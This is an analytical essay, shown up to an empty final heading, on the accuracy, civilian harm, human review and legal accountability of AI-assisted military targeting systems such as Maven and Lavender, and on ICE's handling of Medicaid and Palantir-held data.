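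Human Rights Watch found that people in Xinjiang had no way to obtain redress for what officials did with their data. American courts offer remedies, but the clearest example so far came from a lawsuit brought by states rather than by anyone on a list.

More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general are contesting the transfer of Medicaid data to ICE. Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people* summarises the court filings. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to share some data on immigrants without lawful status, including home addresses. In January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. The judge paused the sharing in late May, and ICE had orders to delete the data it should not have received.

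ICE had trouble deleting the data. Health officials accidentally sent the same dataset again. ICE said its staff deleted that copy and had not used it for law enforcement, but a wider search the next day found that six users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that he couldn't be certain the agency had found every version. The states also learned that ICE had passed the data to Palantir, which said it had since deleted them.

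In a case from Maine, an ICE agent used the agency's case management system, also a Palantir product, to create records on eight people who had been observing immigration arrests and whom he considered potential threats. One of the eight, Carlyn Williams, was returning from Canada with her spouse in March 2026 when border officers subjected them both to extra screening. In September, after the couple had sued, the government acknowledged that the agent's entry had led to the stop, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

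The agent, not an algorithm, picked Williams out and typed in her name and vehicle. The software passed his suspicion on to officers at a border crossing who had no other reason to stop her. ICE is now moving its case records into a larger Palantir system that will also hold "derived analytical data", such as links that software infers between people. Biometric Update found nothing in the public privacy documents about what happens to those inferences when someone corrects or deletes the original record. If the software had linked Williams to another suspect, for instance, correcting her entry might leave that link in place.

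## Are the lists accurate, and what happens to civilian harm?

Armies publish very little about how often their target-generating software is wrong. The few public tests are mostly old and cover image recognition, which is only one step in making a target list. One study has compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the software arrived, but it can't separate the software's effect from that of a change in the rules for strikes.

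### The case that software reduces harm

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before software proposed targets, so software could be far from perfect and still improve on their record. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) gives several American examples, including a 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 staff and patients. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) had already found records of flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in the military's own files.

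Supporters expect automation to help partly because software doesn't get tired. Labelling drone footage is tedious and can lead to burnout and careless errors, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Software can also check video that there were too few analysts to watch, as the Modern War Institute at West Point pointed out.

Maven's screen also puts blue boxes around friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to an encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*. An officer about to order a strike may therefore notice a clinic next to the target without opening another database, but only if someone has added the clinic to the no-strike list.

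*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes the argument more concrete by drawing on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere to identify what led to the harm. In one case, a pilot connected a report of a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software could compare the two locations and warn the pilot. This is a good reason to build such a tool, but it isn't evidence that existing tools have saved anyone.

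Maven's developers mostly make claims about what would have happened if AI had been used. Maven played no part in the mistaken 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians, and one team member later wrote that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that killed friendly forces in 2011. Kraus compares these claims with a Google engineer's complaint that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". He thinks she goes too far, because software can spot civilians people miss, but he considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

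Nobody can test the Kabul claim. Better image recognition might have detected more of the people near the car, but the analysts couldn't have learned from it that one of them worked for an American charity.

### What the accuracy tests measured

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from figures Bloomberg published in 2024. The Kyiv Independent reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven's software about 60%. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%.

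These seem to be detection rates, the share of real tanks that the soldiers and the software each recognised. They don't measure how often the software mistook something else for a tank, which heavily affects the share of a target list that is wrong. The comparison also considers soldiers and software separately, though in practice they work together. If each missed tanks independently of the other, only about 6% of tanks would escape both (16% of 40%). Together they would also produce more false alarms than either would alone.

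Accuracy figures for Maven's first versions vary widely. The software was deployed to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into its first combat trials, it recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited by Trajectory Magazine. Kraus writes that more than half of its early detections were wrong. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. The figures probably cover different places and use different definitions, so they could all be correct, but quoting only one would be misleading.

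A separate Air Force targeting programme had a worse problem. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data in remarks quoted by Air Force Times. If his 25% is the share of detections that were right, a commander who trusted the software's confidence rating would expect one target in ten to be false, when about three in four were.

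The public figures for Maven are old. Developers have since retrained it repeatedly, and the figures don't cover the version that American forces used against Iran in 2026. That version may be much better. The Pentagon could show whether it is by publishing detection and false positive rates from recent operations, broken down by terrain and type of target.

Language models have been tested even less. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that the companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests which decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. Anthropic has tested models on the work of a "targeter", an intelligence officer who finds people and things and locates them precisely. It concluded that even models well short of the most advanced will have military uses. That finding is about what the models can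 do, and doesn't show how many people they would wrongly name in a war.

Even good scores for each part wouldn't establish how accurate the final list is. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which produced *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* with Airwars, points out that these systems chain several algorithms together, each with its own flaws. If a target has to pass through four steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four are right about 81% of the time.

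### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (November 2026), a collaboration between the Intercept and Airwars, examines harm instead of accuracy. It uses Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there, in December 2017, with the two years after. The counts below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

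| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Every measure got worse. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, but narrower than the headline might suggest, because the study doesn't show that Maven caused the increase either.

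The main rival explanation is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more. The Intercept (2021) reported that Trump ended most of the Obama-era rules, which Obama had presented partly as a way to reduce civilian deaths. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more deaths per strike with or without software.

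Later years give some reason to think that policy mattered more than the technology, at least for the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports that the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes in Somalia fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though Maven improved and spread through the armed forces in those years.

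An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes. It covered 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. But its data come from Airwars too, so it isn't an independent check on the Somalia counts.

It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia used the software. Kraus writes that the special operators who first received it found it useless and disconnected it. Later they found that it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably took place without Maven, but the Pentagon keeps secret which ones.

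The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. The change in deaths per strike is similarly uncertain, because a few very deadly strikes can move an average based on 25 deaths.

Official counts would be a poor substitute. In early 2020 US Africa Command said that more than a decade of attacks in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Yet its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The El Buur strike falls within the study's second period. A Pentagon investigation, later published by The Intercept,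 found that the strike had followed standard operating procedures. If so, those procedures permitted a strike that killed a mother and her daughter, and a more accurate algorithm wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision.

Policy change makes it equally hard to prove that Maven did no good, since the toll might have been even higher without it. A convincing study would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon has the records for that. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), in the version on Airwars's site, quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, describing Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That makes Somalia an odd place to try out new targeting software and a poor place to measure its effect.

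### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. That night, three men were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

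Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so it is reported rather than documented. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, which the published account says was the commander's decision. But without the detection, he might never have known about the car. The ability to spot what people miss, which helped during the raid in Somalia, may have led a helicopter to three farm workers in this case.

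### Ras Isa, 2025

On 17 April 2025 the United States bombed Ras Isa, a port in Yemen, during a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of the country's north. In a 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that the strikes killed 80 civilians and injured 171, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars counted at least 84 dead, most of whom worked at the port. Human Rights Watch called the attack an "apparent war crime".

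American forces have used AI to identify targets in Yemen, according to Opinio Juris, but no public evidence ties it to Ras Isa. Under the grades used here, AI's role in this strike is not shown. AI also isn't needed to explain how the port became a target, since ports are on maps and no one has suggested that the bombs were meant for somewhere else. The open questions are why commanders attacked the port with its staff inside and how many deaths they expected. A bad software estimate of civilian losses could have played a part, but there is no public information on whether anyone used such a tool.

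### The Minab school, 2026

At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. The question is how the school came to be on a target list. The early figure of 175 to 180 deaths was probably too high. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's April count of 156 dead, including 73 boys and 47 girls who were pupils. A UN mission counted 157.

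The school was once inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The American target database still classified the school as a naval facility.

The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the newspaper's report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

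The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had been up for at least two years by then, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. An analyst looking carefully at images from that year could have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, and one apparently did.

The role of AI is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators blamed "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Baker's argument that language models had nothing to do with the strike could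 still be right, since Maven includes much more than language models. But his broader claim that people's choices explain the disaster now needs some qualification.

Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon is withholding the inquiry's report. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Until the report comes out, Maven's recommendation of the school is reported but unconfirmed, and outsiders can't tell what "over-reliance" means. It may mean that the software ranked the site highly and staff took the ranking as confirmation that someone had checked the site.

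The wrong database entry is still the better-supported cause. It would have misled even a careful officer working from a paper file, and any recommendation based on it would have been wrong however well the software worked. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't known whether Central Command used it for this one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

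Software might even have prevented the strike. Some targeting specialists want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and require a person to review any discrepancy. Such a program would be much simpler than Maven, and it would have needed only a label saying "school" and someone with time to read the warning.

### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths overall

Even if software makes each recommendation more accurate, civilian deaths can rise when an army carries out more strikes. Better identification also won't prevent bystander deaths in strikes on real military targets.

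Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong target. Each wrong strike kills five civilians, and each correct one kills an average of 0.2 bystanders. The army then acquires software that halves the error rate and lets it strike five times as often. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way for real ones.

| | Strikes | Wrong targets | Deaths in wrong strikes | Deaths in correct strikes | Total deaths |
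|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 10 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Half the error rate | 500 | 25 | 125 | 95 | 220 |
| No errors at all | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, a spokesperson could truthfully say that targeting had become twice as accurate, even though the number of civilians killed had more than tripled. More people would die than before even if the software never picked a wrong target.

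The result depends on what limits the number of strikes. If there are only 100 targets worth attacking and commanders stop there, halving the errors cuts total deaths from 68 to 44. Supporters can also argue that more strikes may end a war sooner or stop attacks on the army's own civilians. Either could be true in a particular war, but supporters would have to show it with more than a better score on an image test.

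The two effects combined in Somalia. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for most of the 54 additional deaths, about 35, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The Yemen campaign is a more extreme case. American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks, and Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. That is about 0.2 deaths per strike, less than half the rate in Somalia after Maven arrived, though the comparison is rough because Airwars may count several strikes as one incident. But the campaign killed nearly three times as many civilians in seven weeks as the strikes in Somalia had in two years. More than a third of the civilians killed in Yemen died at Ras Isa.

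The calculation isn't yet possible for Iran. Hudson, a commentator for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there, but doesn't establish what "supported" means in each case. According to Vision of Humanity, the monitoring group HRANA has recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths, but that figure covers the whole war, in which Israel was also bombing Iran.

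## Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

A person who reviews a target list can catch some of its errors, but their approval isn't evidence that they looked for any. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). His statement doesn't show how many wrong targets those humans stop, and there is no public figure for that number.

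### What a review needs

To change an outcome, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the software, time to use it, training in how the software fails, and the authority to refuse a target without penalty.

Independent information matters most, because without it a reviewer can check only whether a file is complete, not whether it is true. Staff reviewed the school in Minab several times and left it in the database as a naval facility. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 to try to address this problem. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the database containing the Minab entry relies heavily on manual data entry, so it might well count as a non-AI source. A commander could then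 have verified the school against the same incorrect record. The second source has to be independent of the data behind the recommendation, whether or not AI is involved.

Training includes learning how reliable the software's confidence ratings are. The Air Force targeting program, for example, gave ratings far higher than its accuracy justified, which would have misled any reviewer who trusted them.

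It is hard to check from outside whether a reviewer has the authority to refuse a target. A reviewer who refuses one has to defend that decision to a commander who may want more targets, while a wrong approval may never come to light. A rule that lets reviewers refuse won't help much if their superiors judge them by how many targets they approve.

Reviewers' rejections also need to reach the people who train the software. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that Israel's Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the army had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Software trained that way can't learn from reviewers' rejections and may propose the same building again. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since fixed the problem.

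### Twenty seconds per name

One of the six Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 and Local Call said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." He said he reviewed dozens a day and added nothing as a human apart from a "stamp of approval". Another officer defended the practice, saying that in wartime there is no time to examine every junior militant carefully, so you accept the software's margin of error.

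The officers contrasted this with earlier wars, when staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, commanders pressed for more targets. The army approved wide use of Lavender after a check on a sample of its names found 90% correct.

If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. An officer who checked 50 names in a day would have seen about five wrong ones, and at 20 seconds per name he would have had about 17 minutes in total to find them. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a file has the wrong man's photograph, but not to listen to an intercepted call or find out who was carrying a phone last month.

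The army says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own additional restrictions. It called some of the officers' claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were likely incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They rely on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and don't give a review time of their own.

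These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive sets out what analysts should do, while the officer described what he did. Commanders who accept a lower level of confidence may also accept a shorter check. The 20-second check could also have followed a longer review of the name by other analysts. The army's rule is documented, but the 20-second practice is only reported, and nobody outside the army knows how common it was. Records of how long analysts kept each file open would largely settle that question.

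### What careful review costs in staff time

Total review time is the number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each. The table uses 100 targets, the daily output Kohavi claimed for Israel's targets division in 2021, and 5,000, the daily figure linked to Maven.

| Targets | Time on each | Total time | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | less than a tenth of one |
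| 100 | 1 hour | 100 hours | 12.5 |
| 5,000 | 20 seconds | 28 hours | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 417 hours | 52 |
| 5,000 | 1 hour | 5,000 hours | 625 |

Thirteen people working eight-hour shifts could therefore review 100 targets in a day, spending an hour on each. Israel's targets division has hundreds of officers and soldiers, so a careful review of 100 targets a day seems feasible. Reviewing all 37,000 names on Lavender's list at the same pace would take 100 analysts about 46 shifts each. An army at war might well refuse to wait that long, but that would be a decision about staff and priorities, not a technical requirement of the software.

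At 5,000 targets a day, a cell of 20 people, the size the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, would have less than two minutes per target in an eight-hour shift. That is too little time to read an intelligence file, however well trained they are.

This arithmetic can be used to test an official claim. An army that says its staff spent five minutes on each of 5,000 new targets in a day should be able to identify about 52 people who did it. But the arithmetic doesn't show how long any army actually spent. Targets often come in groups, so 12 launchers at one base may share a file and need only one proper check. Staff may also have examined a target months earlier, and a radar station takes less checking than a man whom software has linked to a militia. The figure of 5,000 a day is probably only an estimate of capacity.

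### How people respond to wrong advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the output when it is right.

People have died both because crews relied too much on automated systems and because they failed to heed them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths after the system misidentified aircraft. The Patriot crews tended to rely on the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

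Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people follow advice with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more images with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

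People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it disagreed with them about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. Not every change was a mistake, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong.

The estimated chance that people would change an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make reviewers trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. But these figures compare different people, so they don't show how a course would affect any one person.

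Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more explicit by telling participants that they were flying a drone and that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with the symbol of an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

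The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so 67.3% of the time. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% for initial answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

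The robot's appearance had little effect. People reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Military software looks much more like the text box, but its lack of human features may do little to keep reviewers from deferring to it.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, though Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. They were unsure of their own memory, couldn't look at the symbol again, and got no feedback on their own performance or the robot's. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a partner who seems more competent makes sense if you have no other evidence. An analyst who has only a risk score, and doesn't know how often such scores are wrong, is in much the same position.

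### Are trained officers different?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for soldiers in this kind of test. They noted that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and saw no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from anyone else. Holbrook and colleagues were more cautious. They said their own task bore no resemblance to real military procedures and called for studies with military, police or emergency medical staff.

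In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

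Those percentages look low partly because the advice was correct in about half of the trials. When the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Cadets were about twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

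The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably makes the cadets look more suspicious than they were. If only half of the trials had correct advice, participants must have "rejected" about nine in ten correct recommendations. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer, so the 45% seems to include those who were already right and had no reason to switch.

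The results suggest that trained soldiers follow a machine when it is wrong less often than experiments on the general public would indicate, at least in a simple visual task. But training may not explain the whole gap. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%, hardly better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this and for knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The cadet result is also based on only 20 wrong decisions.

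Cadets are also not experienced officers. They spent about 12 minutes on the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, with no commander waiting for more targets. The AI advising them was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when the machine is consistently accurate. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may therefore be less likely to catch a bad one than a cadet who has seen five mistakes in ten minutes.

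The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission either, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Failing to notice that a naval building had become a school is closer to this kind of error than to a cadet misreading a tail fin.

Other evidence suggests that people are wary of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly. But people may not notice when a machine has influenced them. An officer who would never let software decide whether a strike is right may still rely on it to identify the people in a targeted car.

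Together, the experiments give some support to the idea that independent information matters most. People deferred to the machine most often in Holbrook's task, where the evidence had disappeared from the screen, and least often in the cadets' easy rounds, where they could check the aircraft themselves. But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. A good test would give the same officers the same list of targets, with and without a second source of intelligence, and count the errors they caught.

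### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment?

Critics of military AI usually call for "meaningful human control", which suggests that a person must understand a decision well enough to change it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the armed forces decide how much judgment a situation needs. That could be very little for a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

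That flexibility is the best argument for the Pentagon's wording. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also said the directive containing that wording "absolutely needs updating".

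Critics object that the phrase can mean whatever the Pentagon wants. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) from ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo from January apparently removed the requirement, though Axios still described it as existing policy in July. The critics also include a major, DiNapoli, who argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control.

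On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*). One of them, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, raised the problem of the approval button. A person can approve every target on a list without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly argues, about the House bill, that human control "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

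But "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate". The Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) says that a 20-second assessment can't count as meaningful control. That seems right when the target is a person on Lavender's list, but 20 seconds might be enough to assess a launcher that has just fired a rocket. A better rule would require the army to show what the reviewer looked at besides the software's output, and how often reviewers reject targets.

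### Can software help the reviewer?

A War on the Rocks commentary argues that more automation could improve review. It shares much of the Lantos witnesses' concern but rejects the assumption that every safeguard reduces speed. It proposes a second AI system, a "live red team" that continuously looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to strike. Software could also remind a commander of similar past cases or of an ally's objections.

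An automated check is attractive because it could give reviewers more time for each doubtful target while reducing their total work. Suppose a program compares 5,000 proposed targets with maps, recent images and lists of public services, and finds discrepancies in 250 of them (5%). Reviewing each of those for an hour would take staff 250 hours, whereas spending five minutes on all 5,000 would take 417 hours.

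The danger is that nobody then looks at the other 4,750. If the checking program relies on the same outdated database as the targeting software, it will miss the same errors, and staff may trust the faulty results more because the program did not flag them. War on the Rocks acknowledges a related problem, the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees, and concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

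Random checks would help show how many errors the program misses. With another 100 hours, staff could examine 100 of the targets it passed, and the total would still be under 417 hours. Even if all 100 were correct, up to about 3% of the rest, or roughly 140 targets, could still be wrong.

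## Who is legally responsible when the software names the wrong target?

When an army kills a civilian because software wrongly listed him as a target, the state may well have broken the law of war even if no individual committed a war crime. Carelessness is enough to breach the duty to verify a target, but a war crime usually requires that someone knew, or was almost certain, that the target was a civilian.

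Suppose software lists the only pharmacist in a town held by an armed group as a target, because fighters keep phoning him about prescriptions. An analyst approves his name after 20 seconds, a commander orders the strike, and a bomb kills the pharmacist at home. The company that sold the software had set a low threshold for listing people because the army wanted more names. None of them wanted to kill a pharmacist, so their legal responsibility depends on what each knew and should have checked.

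### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. This duty plainly covers the commander, who decides on the attack, and arguably covers the analyst as someone who helps plan it, especially if nobody checks the name after him. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds them anyway.

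"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Twenty seconds of checking fell far short of what was feasible, because the pharmacist slept at the same address every night and the army had time to look further. An hour with a business register and a few intercepted calls might have shown what he did for a living.

A backlog that the army created should not count as an excuse, even if the analyst had hundreds of other names to review that day. Otherwise, the army could weaken the duty by lengthening the list.

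The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who is given 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. His legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. The officer authorises the strike, then spends six months wondering what standard he should have applied, because published Australian doctrine doesn't set one for AI recommendations. The article suggests that the adviser first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and it reminds officers that they can refuse to authorise a strike.

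The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out that the law of war assumes the people using a system remain aware of what it produces or in control of it. An analyst who sees a score and a photograph, but not how the score was calculated, doesn't fit that assumption well.

### What the analyst had to know

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It does not list failure to verify a target as a crime. Article 30 (full text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*) normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and they know a fact only if they are aware of it. The table applies this to the analyst.

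| What he believed about the pharmacist | Usual legal term | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| He was a civilian | Direct intent | Yes |
| He was almost certainly a civilian | Knowledge | Probably |
| He might be a civilian, and the analyst took the risk | Recklessness or *dolus eventualis* | No, on the strict reading |
| He was a fighter, but a proper check would have shown otherwise | Negligence | No |

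The analyst in the example falls in the last row. He meant to approve a strike on the man in the file, but he thought the man was a fighter. An honest mistake of fact removes the intent, even if the mistake was careless. Automation bias therefore helps the defence, because an analyst who trusts the software too much sincerely believes its output.

A prosecutor could try to get round this by looking at the whole list. If 10% of the names are wrong, as the Israeli army's check of a sample from Lavender reportedly found, an analyst who approves 50 of them can be 99.5% sure that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent. The prosecutor could then argue that the analyst is aware he will approve a civilian in the ordinary course of events, even if he can't say which one. The defence would answer that each man was 90% likely to be a fighter and that the crime concerns each attack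 separately. It could add that the prosecutor's argument would make every army criminal, because every army knows some strikes in a long campaign will go wrong.

That defence gets weaker as more of the names on the list are wrong. With the low threshold in the earlier example, 61% were wrong. An analyst who knew this would be approving people who were more likely to be civilians than fighters, and a court might infer that he didn't care whom the strikes hit. Even so, 61% is far below the near certainty that ICC judges have looked for.

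### Is recklessness enough?

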